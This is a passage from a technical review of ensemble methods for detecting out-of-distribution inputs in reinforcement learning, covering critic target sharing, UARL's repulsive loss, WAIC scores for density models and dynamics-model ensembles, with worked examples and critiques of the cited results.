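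Independent targets avoid this. A critic whose third weight is w learns 0.9 × 20w = 18w for the second transition. At (0, −0.5, 4) it predicts −0.5 × 18w + 4w = −5w. Across critics, these predictions have mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so the lower bound is −5, which is pessimistic as intended.

The trouble arises because the second training label affects the prediction at (0, −0.5, 4) with a negative sign. Extrapolation often works like this. If a straight line runs through two points, pulling its right-hand point down lifts the line to the left of the other point. Ghasemipour and colleagues derive the general result for very wide networks. Let C be the matrix of weights with which the training labels determine the predictions at the next inputs, let δ be what remains there of a critic's random initial function after training, and let A be the standard deviation of δ across critics. After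 many rounds, the penalties at the next inputs are

shared targets: (I + γC + γ²C² + …) A

independent targets: the standard deviation of (I + γC + γ²C² + …) δ.

A standard deviation cannot be negative, but the first expression can be if C has negative entries.

To see how easily the shared penalty can turn into a bonus, they simulated linear critics on random datasets of 25 transitions, with 30 numbers for each state and 30 for each action. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which the values would have diverged. In 221 of the remaining runs, or at least 22%, the penalty became a bonus for at least one next input. But the states, actions and rewards were pure noise, and a run counted even if only one of its 25 next inputs was affected.

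### Independent against shared targets in practice

Model standard-deviation gradients (MSG) gives each critic its own target and penalises disagreement between critics only when the policy chooses actions, usually by subtracting four or eight standard deviations of their value estimates. Some settings add a second term that lowers the value of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones, whether or not the critics disagree.

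The ablation changed two lines of code so that the critics shared targets. In the hardest test, a set of mazes, a four-legged robot had to combine pieces of recorded journeys to reach a goal. Agents with shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 critics, whether the targets were built from the minimum or from the mean minus the standard deviation. With independent targets, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two datasets for the largest maze using 64 critics, and 46.8 and 58.2 using 4. The best earlier method scored 39.6 and 47.5.

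The results on the simpler robots are harder to interpret. With 4 critics, the shared mean minus standard deviation did worse than a single network. According to the main text, the shared minimum performed about as well as MSG at this size, but according to the appendix it was far behind. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's performance dropped on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues, however, obtained excellent results on the same robots with a shared minimum, and adding critics helped. The hopper may explain part of the gap, since their plain ensemble of 50 also failed on several hopper datasets, but only 4 of the 12 datasets use the hopper. The algorithms differ in other details, and neither paper establishes which of them matter. The theorem shows that shared targets can fail, and the maze results fit that prediction, but the ablation did not test whether optimistic penalties caused the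 failures.

Shared pessimistic targets remain in use. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, subtract a further multiple α of the standard deviation from the critics' minimum estimate and train all critics on the result. With two critics, the minimum already equals the mean minus one standard deviation, so an α of 0.2 raises the multiple from 1 to 1.2. On six simulated robots that learned by interaction, this setting improved average returns by 18.5% over one standard algorithm and 18.8% over SAC, based on the best score from each run. They also report gains on fixed datasets. The objection to shared targets applies here in principle, though a mild penalty can do less harm.

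Ghasemipour and colleagues tested independent targets with three ensemble designs that need less computation. One used output heads on a shared network, as in the gridworld detectors, and in the other two the members shared most of their weights. All three were competitive on the simpler robots but failed in the mazes with most settings. In *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024), groups of dropout networks also failed to learn from fixed datasets.

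### Measuring the separation directly

An and colleagues compared seen with unseen actions in two experiments. In the first, they trained SAC with 10 critics on HalfCheetah and measured how much the critics disagreed about actions from the policy that had collected the data and about uniformly random actions. The standard deviation of the critics' estimates was higher for random actions throughout training, and so was the penalty from taking the minimum estimate. The difference in penalty grew with the number of critics, as the formula for the minimum predicts even if the standard deviations stay the same.

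The second experiment compared EDAC with a more obvious diversity term, one that rewards variance between the critics' values on recorded actions. Both used the same number of critics on Walker2d with expert data. With a weight of 50 on the variance term, the values grew until they overflowed. The other settings gave these results:

| Diversity term | Return | Standard deviation, recorded actions | Standard deviation, random actions |
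|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of values, weight 100 | 20 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Variance of values, weight 200 | 368 | 10.6 | 15.1 |
| Gradient similarity (EDAC) | 5,236 | 1.2 | 10.5 |

Rewarding variance made the critics disagree about recorded actions as well as random ones, so their disagreement was only 1.3 to 1.4 times as high on random actions. With the gradient term, the ratio was almost 9. A detector needs the kind of diversity the gradient term produces, which changes how predictions extend to unfamiliar inputs without changing them on familiar ones.

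The comparison lacks a plain ensemble, so it does not show how much of the separation EDAC's term added. Averages also reveal little about how much the two groups overlap, and an AUROC would be needed to measure that. Uniformly random actions are easy to detect. The policy's own proposals often lie close to recorded actions, where aligned gradients are harmful, and the paper gives no figures for disagreement in that region.

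A good penalty also serves a different purpose from a good detector. An and colleagues want the policy to use unseen actions when the critics can predict their value confidently, and EDAC's policies moved further from the recorded actions than those of a leading method that penalises all unseen actions. A detector would have to flag unseen actions even when EDAC is right to allow them.

Independent targets widen this difference. Ghasemipour and colleagues took a policy that always moves right along a line, deleted all data from the middle third, and plotted the critics' spread at each position. With independent targets, the spread was wide inside the gap and also to its left, where data was plentiful but the policy would have to cross the gap later. A detector of unseen actions that relied on this spread would raise false alarms to the left of the gap. The experiment also limits what the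 theory can explain. The pattern faded as the networks grew wider under the scaling the theorem assumes, and it survived at every width only under a different scaling that lets wide networks learn features.

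## Critics pushed apart on perturbed simulations

EDAC, the gradient-diversity method for fixed datasets, is designed to increase return, and any gain in detection is a by-product. To target detection directly, a designer can give the ensemble examples from outside its training data and train the members to disagree on them. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) do this with simulated robots whose physics they alter, in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*. Their method, uncertainty-aware RL (UARL), adapts a supervised-learning loss from *Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks* by Wabartha, Durand and colleagues (2020).

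### Networks that must differ from a reference

A diversely extrapolated ensemble starts with a reference network g, which learns the training data in the ordinary way. Each member fᵢ then learns the same data but pays a penalty for resembling g at a set of inputs X′ just outside the data, called repulsive locations. Its loss is

average over the data of (fᵢ(x) − y)² + λ · average over X′ of exp(−(fᵢ(x) − g(x))² / 2σ²).

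The penalty is 1 where a member matches the reference, 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ, so moving beyond 3σ reduces it very little. Wabartha and colleagues create repulsive locations by adding noise to the training inputs, editing images or using a related dataset. They expect disagreement at the edge of the data to spread outwards.

They prove that a linear member with more parameters than data points can fit the data perfectly and still differ from g by any amount at one repulsive location. The features of that location must not be a linear combination of the training inputs' features, because otherwise the labels already determine the prediction there.

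The penalty compares each member only with g, so two members could both settle at g + 3σ and agree. Wabartha and colleagues warn of this in a regression problem with one input. To address it, they draw a separate σ for each member, between 0.001 and about 0.3. The penalty does little to push a member with σ = 0.01 more than 0.03 from g, but it may push one with σ = 0.3 as far as 0.9, so the two differ even when they are on the same side of g. Penalizing similarity between members would be more direct but would require training them together.

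In one experiment, an ensemble of classifiers learned to recognize handwritten digits, with images of clothing as repulsive locations. When tested on letters, each network was almost certain of its answer, with an average entropy of 0.04, but the networks were certain of different digits, so their averaged prediction had an entropy of 1.56. Outlier exposure, which trains a single network to give every class equal probability on the same clothing images, did better than the ensemble on Japanese characters but was extremely confident about half of the letters. Both methods used the same extra data, so the difference in results came from how they used it.

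### From a reference network to the critic's own target

UARL replaces the labels with bootstrapped targets. One policy collects a nominal dataset D in the original simulation and a repulsive dataset D′ in a simulation with altered physics. For each transition, critic i has the target yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's action in the next state. The critic minimises

average over D of (Qᵢ(s, a) − yᵢ)² + λ · average over D′ of exp(−(Qᵢ(s, a) − yᵢ)² / 2δ²).

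On nominal data, this is ordinary value learning. On repulsive data, the critic is penalized for matching its own target, which is used in place of the reference network. Danesh and colleagues adjust λ during training so that the penalty makes up about 10% of the total loss. They set δ to 0.01 for every critic, whereas Wabartha and colleagues drew σ separately for each member. They also tried other values of λ and δ in 450 runs, but measured return, not detection.

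The critics do not take the robot's mass as an input. When a heavier robot takes a familiar action in a familiar state, both parts of the loss therefore act on the same input, and the fit to nominal data limits how far the critics can diverge. Their disagreement can grow mainly where the altered physics leads to states or actions missing from the nominal data.

### Why the critics should spread at all

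UARL's penalty does not compare the critics with one another. It pushes each critic further from its target, upward if the critic is above the target and downward if it is below. The critics therefore separate only if their random starting weights put them on different sides of their targets, or if some move further than others. If each critic were equally likely to start on either side, independently of the others, ten critics would all start on the same side 0.2% of the time, but two critics would do so half of the time. UARL uses two critics in its experiments on simulated robots and on the real robot.

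A change in the physics can also shift every critic's error in the same direction. Suppose a heavier robot earns less reward, so that values learned on nominal data are on average 9 points above the new targets, with a standard deviation of 9 between critics. About 84% of critics are above their targets, and two critics are on opposite sides of their targets only 27% of the time. In the other cases, the penalty pushes both critics in the same direction.

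Bootstrapping can turn a small push at each step into a large difference between critics. If a critic exceeds its target by 0.03, or 3δ, at every step of a long trajectory, and γ is 0.99, its values end up 0.03 / (1 − 0.99) = 3 points higher than they would be without the penalty. If another critic stays 0.03 below its target, its values end up 3 points lower, and the variance between the two is 9. If both stay above, both rise by 3 and the variance is 0. The average variance over a rollout can still rise, because the rollout passes through many regions of the state space, and in some of them one critic may be above its target while the other is below.

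The size of the effect is hard to predict because the weight λ changes. With a fixed weight, the push almost vanishes once a critic is more than 0.05 from its target. But λ rises as the penalty falls, which can keep the critics moving. Danesh and colleagues do not analyse how far the critics move. Drawing a separate δ for each critic would be a simple way to restore the original method's safeguard.

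### Widening the simulation until the variance falls

The penalty is part of a procedure for training robots in simulation. Domain randomisation varies physical parameters such as mass and friction during training, in the hope that the real robot falls within the range. Too narrow a range leaves the policy unprepared, and trying it on the robot to find out may cause damage. UARL decides from a small dataset that a safe policy has already collected in the target environment. It uses this data only for testing:

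1. Collect nominal data in the original simulation and repulsive data in a slightly wider one.
2. Train the policy and the critics with the loss above.
3. Compute the critics' variance on the target data, and deploy the policy if it is below a threshold τ.
4. Otherwise, add the repulsive data to the nominal data, widen the range again, collect new repulsive data, fine-tune and return to step 3.

The critics thus learn in one round to agree about physics on which the previous round trained them to disagree. If the variance never falls below τ, Danesh and colleagues advise stopping and re-examining the simulation or the target data.

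The target data contains the states and actions of the safe policy. The new policy may reach other states, which the test does not cover. Danesh and colleagues also acknowledge that low variance is necessary but not sufficient for an environment to be familiar, because critics can agree by coincidence.

*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) similarly uses a fixed set of real observations to rank policies trained in simulation. It fits a density model to a policy network's internal activations in simulation, then uses the model to measure how probable the network's activations are on real observations. It scales this score and the policy's performance in simulation to between 0 and 1 and multiplies them, so the worst-performing policy always scores zero. A policy with low variance can still perform badly, and in their robot trial Danesh and colleagues required good performance as well as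 low variance.

### A lower bound that does not follow

Danesh and colleagues support the variance test with a theorem, Proposition 4.3, that a change in the physics must change the true values. Let φ be the nominal physical parameters, φₜ those of the target, and Q_φ and Q_φₜ the policy's true value functions under each. The proposition claims that the largest difference between the two functions is at least

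γ(L_R + L_T · ℓ) / (1 + γ) · ‖φₜ − φ‖.

Here ℓ measures how steeply Q_φₜ changes between inputs. L_R and L_T are Lipschitz constants, or upper limits on rates of change. L_R limits how fast the reward changes with the state and action. In the proof, L_T limits how fast the distribution of next states changes with the parameters.

The proof applies one exact round of bootstrapping to Q_φₜ under the wrong parameters φ and lets b be the largest resulting change. It correctly shows that the gap between the value functions is at least b / (1 + γ). The Lipschitz conditions then give b an upper limit of B = γ(L_R + L_T · ℓ)‖φₜ − φ‖. The proposition replaces b with B, which is invalid because b can be much smaller than B. With γ = 0.9, B = 19 and b = 1.9, the proposition gives a gap of at least 10, but the proof establishes only a gap of at least 1.

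A parameter with no effect gives a counterexample. Suppose φ is the colour of the floor in a gridworld where colour affects neither rewards nor movement. The value functions are then identical, but the proposition implies a positive gap whenever L_R is positive. Choosing a larger L_R makes the implied gap arbitrarily large, since a rate of change that never exceeds 1 also never exceeds 1,000.

Lipschitz conditions do support an upper bound, which the same appendix derives. The gap is at most γ / (1 − γ) times the same bracket and parameter distance, so small changes in physics cause limited changes in value. This helps judge whether a policy will still work, but it does not guarantee that a detector will flag the change.

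Even a valid lower bound would not be enough, because a gap between two true value functions is not a disagreement between critics trained on one of them. If both critics keep predicting the nominal value for a heavier robot, they share the error and their variance stays at zero. The paper's own decomposition separates the two quantities:

mean squared error = variance + (mean prediction − true value)².

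High variance implies error, but an error the critics share appears only in the last term. A further proposition, that high variance indicates an OOD environment, assumes that training has already made the critics agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Where the threshold lies

The paper describes the threshold τ inconsistently. The main text sets it at the 5th percentile of the variances in 100 familiar rollouts and classifies anything above it as OOD. Taken literally, this would flag 95% of familiar data. In the figure captions, the line is a 95% confidence interval for familiar samples, and familiar curves should lie below it and OOD curves above. That fits a threshold with 95% of familiar scores below it, so "5th percentile" probably refers to the top 5%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same level,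 the 95th percentile of scores from 50 familiar rollouts in simulation or 10 on a real robot.

The appendix recommends yet another rule. With *v* for the variance on familiar data and N for the number of critics, it sets

τ = v + z · √v / √N,

where z is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The formula adds a standard deviation to a variance, so the result depends on the units of reward. With two critics and v = 0.5, the threshold is 1.32, or 2.6 times v. If every reward and value were ten times as large, v would be 50 and the threshold 58.2, only 1.16 times v. The same inputs would then raise more alarms, although nothing but the units had changed.

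Another option is conformal prediction, which *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* uses to calibrate its uncertainty threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the ranked uncertainty scores of held-out data. This keeps the false-alarm rate near the chosen level whatever units the scores are in, as long as later familiar data resembles the held-out data.

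### Heavier and slipperier simulated robots

The main detection test used the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Danesh and colleagues widened the range of its mass to reach 5 and then 10 times the original. At each stage they plotted the critics' variance over 100 rollouts, using five random seeds. They added UARL to AWAC, an offline method that imitates the recorded actions its critics rate highly, and compared it with plain AWAC and four uncertainty-based methods. The four were EDAC; PBRL and RORL, which penalise unfamiliar actions during training; and DARL, which uses a distance-aware estimate of uncertainty.

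Only UARL kept familiar rollouts below the threshold and OOD rollouts above it at all three stages. EDAC separated the two well after the first round of fine-tuning but rarely after the second. DARL separated them only before fine-tuning, and PBRL and RORL did not separate them. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* also reports that PBRL's uncertainty did not match the OOD region when the unfamiliar data came from an expert policy. Both negative results for PBRL come from papers that propose a competing method.

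In the first stage, plain AWAC is UARL with λ = 0, so comparing them isolates the combined effect of the penalty and the perturbed data. The other comparisons are less controlled. EDAC ran with ten critics and a fixed diversity weight, although An and colleagues had tuned both for each task. UARL also had examples of altered physics that it could use to make its critics disagree. A single network trained to distinguish nominal from perturbed data would be a stronger baseline, like outlier exposure in the image experiment.

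The appendix extends the plots to four robots, to starting noise and friction as well as mass, and to a second offline method, CQL, which keeps its value estimates deliberately low. Danesh and colleagues report that UARL separated the groups better than the plain methods across these settings. They give no AUROC or false-positive rates, and the changes differ greatly in size:

| Robot | Mass, as a multiple of the original | Friction coefficient |
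|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 → 5 → 10 → 15 | 1 → 1.25 → 1.5 → 1.75 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 → 1.05 → 1.1 → 1.15 | 0.4 → 0.5 → 0.6 → 0.7 |
| Swimmer | 1 → 5 → 10 → 15 | 0.1 → 0.5 → 1 → 1.5 |
| Walker2d | 1 → 1.1 → 1.2 → 1.3 | 0.9 → 2 → 3 → 4 |

A detection rate for a HalfCheetah that is 5% heavier would be informative, because such a small change is harder to detect than an Ant with five times its usual mass. The Hopper, for which An and colleagues needed the most critics, appears in the return experiments but not in the detection plots.

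Some rollouts labeled OOD may also resemble data the critics have already trained on. This happens if their mass lies in the current repulsive range. Only rollouts outside that range test whether the critics' disagreement extends beyond it.

An experiment with HalfCheetah did go beyond the range. Training used a nominal friction of 0.5 and a repulsive friction of 0.6, and the friction then jumped from 0.5 to 0.8 during an episode. UARL's variance rose sharply above the threshold after the jump, so training on a small change in friction had enabled the critics to detect a larger one. Three comparison methods, H2O, VGDF and RLPD, did not respond to the jump, but they had trained on 99 rollouts from the target environment, where the friction was 0.8, so the new friction was not OOD for them and they had not missed a detection.

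Danesh and colleagues also checked whether low variance predicts good performance. They trained UARL on the Ant through three stages, with AWAC and with CQL, and ran each policy in the simulated target environment regardless of the threshold. With each stage, the variance on target data fell and the return rose. They took this as support for deploying a policy only when its variance is low enough. However, training on a wider range of masses could cause both trends by itself. Comparing policies from the same stage would show whether those with lower variance also perform better.

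### The walking robot

The hardware trial used ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Danesh and colleagues trained it using PPO with two critics that evaluated the same policy, unlike the PPO ensemble of Bykovets and colleagues, where each critic followed a different policy. In simulation, UARL separated familiar conditions from an unfamiliar added mass and from a slippery floor, while with plain PPO the familiar and unfamiliar conditions overlapped heavily. UARL and plain PPO earned nearly identical returns.

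For the target data, the researchers recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the real robot. When training used an added mass between −1 and 1 kg, the critics' variance on these runs exceeded the threshold, so they did not deploy the policy. They widened the range to ±3 kg and fine-tuned for 1,000 steps, and the variance fell below the threshold. They widened the range of ground friction in the same way. The policy then walked in 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and resin-coated terrazzo, with a 3 kg payload to test its robustness. It completed every run without excessive motor currents or overheating.

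Danesh and colleagues call the veto correct, but they did not run the vetoed policy in the trial, and it might have walked just as well. The successful runs show that the final policy worked, but they don't show that the variance test could distinguish a safe policy from an unsafe one. The simulator's default range of ±5 kg also covers the payload, so a policy trained on that range would have been a useful comparison.

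The threshold also changed between the two decisions because they recalculated it for the wider nominal range, so the pass could reflect a higher threshold as well as a lower variance. With only two critics, the variance is also noisy. By the formula for very wide networks, its standard deviation on a single input is 141% of its mean. Averaging over whole runs reduces this noise for a deployment decision, but an alarm based on single steps can't use that average.

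### Changes of a different kind

UARL varies one parameter at a time, and its detection tests alter that same parameter. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that varying parameters separately may miss interactions between them. A deployed robot may also encounter a fault that no one thought to simulate.

Some evidence of transfer comes from earlier work by Wabartha and colleagues, who trained ten image networks to imitate a simulated arm reaching for a red sphere. They used green spheres as the repulsive examples and yellow ones to choose the settings. An ordinary ensemble was more certain about unseen blue spheres than about the familiar red ones. The diverse ensemble was less certain about blue spheres and about a red rectangle, although its repulsive examples differed from the training images only in colour. Wabartha and colleagues suggest that the penalty had altered the networks' whole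 representation of the target. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased uncertainty on both unfamiliar targets, but also on the red spheres, so a general loss of confidence can be mistaken for transfer.

For robots, whether training critics to disagree about one fault helps them detect another probably depends on whether both faults lead to similar states. If extra mass and a weak motor both make a robot walk with its body low, critics trained to disagree about the heavy robot may also disagree about the weak one. A slippery floor might instead produce sideways speeds that no heavy robot reached, and there the critics would differ only because of their random starting weights. The existing simulations could be used to test this by evaluating critics trained with perturbed mass, friction or starting noise on all three changes. Of the nine resulting AUROC values per robot, six would measure detection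 of a change that the repulsive data did not contain.

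## Ensembles of density models and models of the environment

Value networks can learn to ignore anything that does not affect the return, such as the floor colour in the earlier example. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) describes an extreme case for classifiers. If the first pixel of every training image reveals its class, a classifier can ignore the other pixels, and it will then be confident about any image with an ordinary first pixel. A density model has to account for the whole observation, so a low density from even a single model should indicate that the input is unfamiliar.

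### Unfamiliar images with a higher density

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a model can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. They used Glow, a network that turns an image into a list of random-looking numbers through a series of invertible steps. The image's density is the density of those numbers under a bell curve, corrected for how much the steps stretch the space around the image. The results below are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

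| Trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) | New CIFAR-10 images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | New FashionMNIST images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flagged low densities would have accepted the house numbers and flagged the photographs. Two other kinds of density model showed the same effect, but a Glow trained on house numbers gave the photographs a lower density than the house numbers.

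A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that each pixel value in the training images has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the density model fits a bell curve to each value separately. For images whose values have mean 0 and variance v, the average log density per value is a constant minus v/2. Familiar images therefore score 0.5 below the constant. Unfamiliar images with a variance of 0.25 score only 0.125 below it, so their log density is higher by 0.375 per value, or 1,152 over 3,072 values (in natural logarithms). The density is highest where every value is 0, but hardly any training image lies near that point, because some of its thousands of values always deviate from 0.

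Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so Nalisnick and colleagues say they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. Greying an image, which moves its pixel values towards the middle of the range, raised its density. Images of one constant colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

For a version of Glow that stretches space equally around every image, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the house numbers' advantage in average log density as

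(12.3a₁² + 6.5a₂² + 14.5a₃²) / 2σ².

The coefficients are the differences in variance between the two datasets in the three colour channels. The values a₁ to a₃ depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the bell curve. Since squares cannot be negative, no choice of weights reverses the preference. The members of a homogeneous ensemble would therefore share this error regardless of their random starts. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows from different random starts and averaged their likelihoods, the house numbers kept almost the same advantage.

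### Subtracting the members' variance

An average discards the spread between the members. Choi and colleagues use it, scoring an input by

S(x) = mean of log pₖ(x) − variance of log pₖ(x),

where pₖ(x) is the density that member k assigns to x. A low score indicates an OOD input. The formula comes from statistics, where it is called the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC). Three invented inputs show how it works:

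| Input | Log densities of five members | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −99, −100, −100, −100, −101 | −100 | 0.4 | −100.4 |
| Unfamiliar, members differ | −60, −75, −80, −85, −100 | −80 | 170 | −250 |
| Unfamiliar, members agree | −79, −80, −80, −80, −81 | −80 | 0.4 | −80.4 |

The second input has a higher mean density than the familiar one, but its high variance lowers its score far below any reasonable threshold. All the members wrongly assign high density to the third input, and it gets the best score of the three. Subtracting the variance corrects only errors that differ between members.

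The score also depends on the units. If these inputs had 100 pixel values each and the log densities were divided by 100, the familiar input would score about −1.00 and the second −0.817, so the second would pass as familiar. With whole-image log densities, even a small relative disagreement between members lowers the score substantially. The gap of about 3,300 bits in the Glow experiment equals about 2,290 in natural logarithms. If the members agreed perfectly on photographs, a standard deviation of 48 on house numbers, or only 0.022 bits per dimension, would cancel this gap, because 48² is about 2,300. Subtracting the variance of five models can therefore detect images that averaging alone misses.

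Choi and colleagues trained five models with the same architecture on the full dataset and varied only the initialisation, so the ensembles were homogeneous. They used Glow for CIFAR-10 and, for the greyscale images, variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. The table compares the AUROC of one model's likelihood with that of the ensemble score.

| Trained on | OOD inputs | One model | Ensemble score |
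|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet photographs | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mirrored CIFAR-10 images | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| FashionMNIST | Letters in many typefaces | 0.920 | 0.987 |
| Normal card payments | Fraudulent payments | 0.946 | 0.947 |

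The ensemble score completely fixed the worst failure, but it added almost nothing on card payments, the only test without images. On handwritten digits, it also did worse than a score from a single autoencoder, which reached 0.871 by measuring how far an image's code lies from the codes expected in advance. In early experiments, the FashionMNIST autoencoders failed on every OOD dataset until the researchers changed the balance between the two parts of the training loss. They made this change after seeing the failures, which a designer without OOD examples could not see.

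Choi and colleagues doubted that their own score should work. When they fitted ten Gaussians to slightly different samples of the same data, the score, like the density itself, was highest at the centre, where real data is rare. In theory, the score should therefore miss house numbers. They suggest that it detects them because house numbers differ enough from photographs for their likelihood to depend strongly on each network's random initialization. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that their own formula does not cover these Glow models, whose steps change volume by amounts that depend on the image. Neither explanation guarantees that the ensemble members will disagree on other kinds of unfamiliar images.

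In the same paper, Choi and colleagues also tried generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Each discriminator in an ensemble trains against a different generator, so each learns a different boundary around the real data. Disagreement among the discriminators detected OOD images far better than a single discriminator did, but no better than the score from density models. Choi and colleagues suggest using their method as an exploration bonus in RL, but they did not test it on an RL agent.

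### Density over the course of an episode

In a control task, familiar observations can have a low density simply because they are brief. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) ran trained policies on four simulated machines: a cart balancing a pole, a running HalfCheetah and two robot arms, Pusher and Reacher. From a random step until the end of each episode, they changed the masses, altered the actions or applied an outside force. They labelled transitions before that step as familiar and later ones as OOD.

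When the disturbance changed a quantity by only 1%, the return hardly changed and no detector worked well. A density model that fitted one bell curve to the observations did much worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.27 on CartPole and 0.23 on Pusher. In both tasks the machine moves quickly into a stable position and then stays there. The opening movement makes up little of the data, so it has a low density, and most of it happens before the disturbance, so the model gave its highest anomaly scores to normal behaviour.

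### The smallest error among a thousand predictions

The detector that Haider and colleagues propose models how the environment responds to actions. It builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), which used similar ensembles for planning. Five networks each take the current state and action and output a mean and a variance for every number in the next state. They start from different random weights and train on different resamples of the same data, so this too is a homogeneous ensemble. At each step the detector does the following:

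1. It draws 200 possible next states from each network's prediction, 1,000 in all.
2. It waits for the actual next state and computes the average squared error of each draw.
3. It uses the smallest of the 1,000 errors as the OOD score.

Suppose all five networks predict a position of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 1,000 draws will typically be about 5.3. If ordinary noise moves the machine to 5.2, some draw will be very close and the score will be near zero. If a push moves it to 6, even the nearest draw will have a squared error of about 0.5. Haider and colleagues found that the minimum error worked better than the mean, median or maximum. With enough draws, the minimum error would approach zero for any outcome, but this did not happen with 200 draws per network, partly because a draw has to match every number in the state at once.

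With disturbances of up to 100%, the AUROC was:

| Detector | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve fitted to observations | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent predictor of Danesh and Fern | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Nearest recorded transitions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Dynamics ensemble, smallest error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The ensemble's clearest advantage was on CartPole, where the policy countered the disturbances so well that the return fell by only 2%. The states stayed normal, but the actions no longer had their usual effects. The nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to recorded combinations of state, action and next state, matched the ensemble on HalfCheetah and required no network training.

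Haider and colleagues also tested sensor faults on seven tasks from Danesh and Fern. Their ensemble's average AUROC was higher than the recurrent predictor's published results on three tasks and lower on four. The ensemble was weakest on slow sensor drift, with an AUROC of 0.57 on CartPole, where the return fell from 500 to 468. They could not reproduce the published results, so the comparison is uncertain.

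Setting a threshold was harder than ranking the transitions. On CartPole, using the highest error in five clean validation episodes as the threshold gave an F1 score of 0.92, while using the average error gave 0.62. On HalfCheetah, the highest error gave 0.60 and the average gave 0.83. Haider and colleagues attribute this reversal to episode length. Five HalfCheetah episodes contain 5,000 steps, against 1,000 for CartPole, and more steps produce more extreme errors. The 0.83 is also less impressive than it looks, because on balanced data a detector that caught every OOD transition and flagged half of the familiar ones would score 0.80.

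### Prediction error against disagreement

The researchers also tried scores from the same ensemble that do not use the smallest error, including the variance of all 1,000 predictions and the probability density that the ensemble assigned to the observed next state.

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
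| Density of the observed next state | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Smallest error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Both scores that used the observed next state did better than the variance on every task. Haider and colleagues conjecture that the ensemble members often make similar mistakes on anomalous states and are too confident about them.

On a familiar state, however, agreement can be correct. If gravity doubles, as in the earlier example, the networks still have plenty of data for the current state and action. Even a more diverse ensemble should agree, so only the observed next state can reveal the change. CartPole fits this explanation, because its policy kept the states familiar and the variance did no better than chance. Reacher fits less well, because its return changed by 12% and the variance still scored only 0.48.

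The variance score in this test also mixed disagreement with predicted noise. It is the variance of all the draws, which equals the average noise variance that the members predict plus the variance of their means. If five members agree exactly on the mean and each predicts a noise variance of 4, the score is 4. If they each predict a noise variance of 0.1 and their means have a variance of 1, the score is only 1.1, even though the members disagree only in this second case. A score using only the variance of the means might have done better.

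The labelling may also have affected the comparison. Mittag and colleagues, in their work on transition irreversibility, object to comparing scores from before and after a disturbance within one episode. A learned model's errors often rise late in an episode, for example when a machine touches the ground, so a detector can seem to respond to a disturbance that had no effect. The 1% disturbances provide a rough check for the smallest error. Its AUROC on them was between 0.47 and 0.58, so the late rise in errors probably explains little of its success with severe disturbances. There is no such check for the variance. If the members disagreed more during the brief opening movements, the labelling would have lowered the variance's AUROC, as it did for the density models. OOD-RL-Bench avoids this problem by comparing both kinds of score with clean scores from the same time steps.

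A detector that uses the smallest prediction error among the members can also miss an unfamiliar state. Suppose the environment has not changed but the state is unfamiliar, and five members predict positions of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the robot moves to 6, the smallest error is about zero, even though four of the five members were wrong. The variance of the predictions, which is 2, would show that they are unreliable. Greater diversity on unfamiliar inputs would raise the variance further, which helps a detector that uses disagreement, but it would also make it more likely that one member is right by luck, which can harm a detector that uses the smallest error.

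*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) raises a related objection, that the method of Haider and colleagues cannot tell when an unfamiliar state caused an alarm. The paper distinguishes cases where the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training from cases where the environment's transition function differs from the one in training. A detector could use the same ensemble for both, measuring disagreement to detect the first and prediction error to detect the second.

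### Whether designed diversity helps

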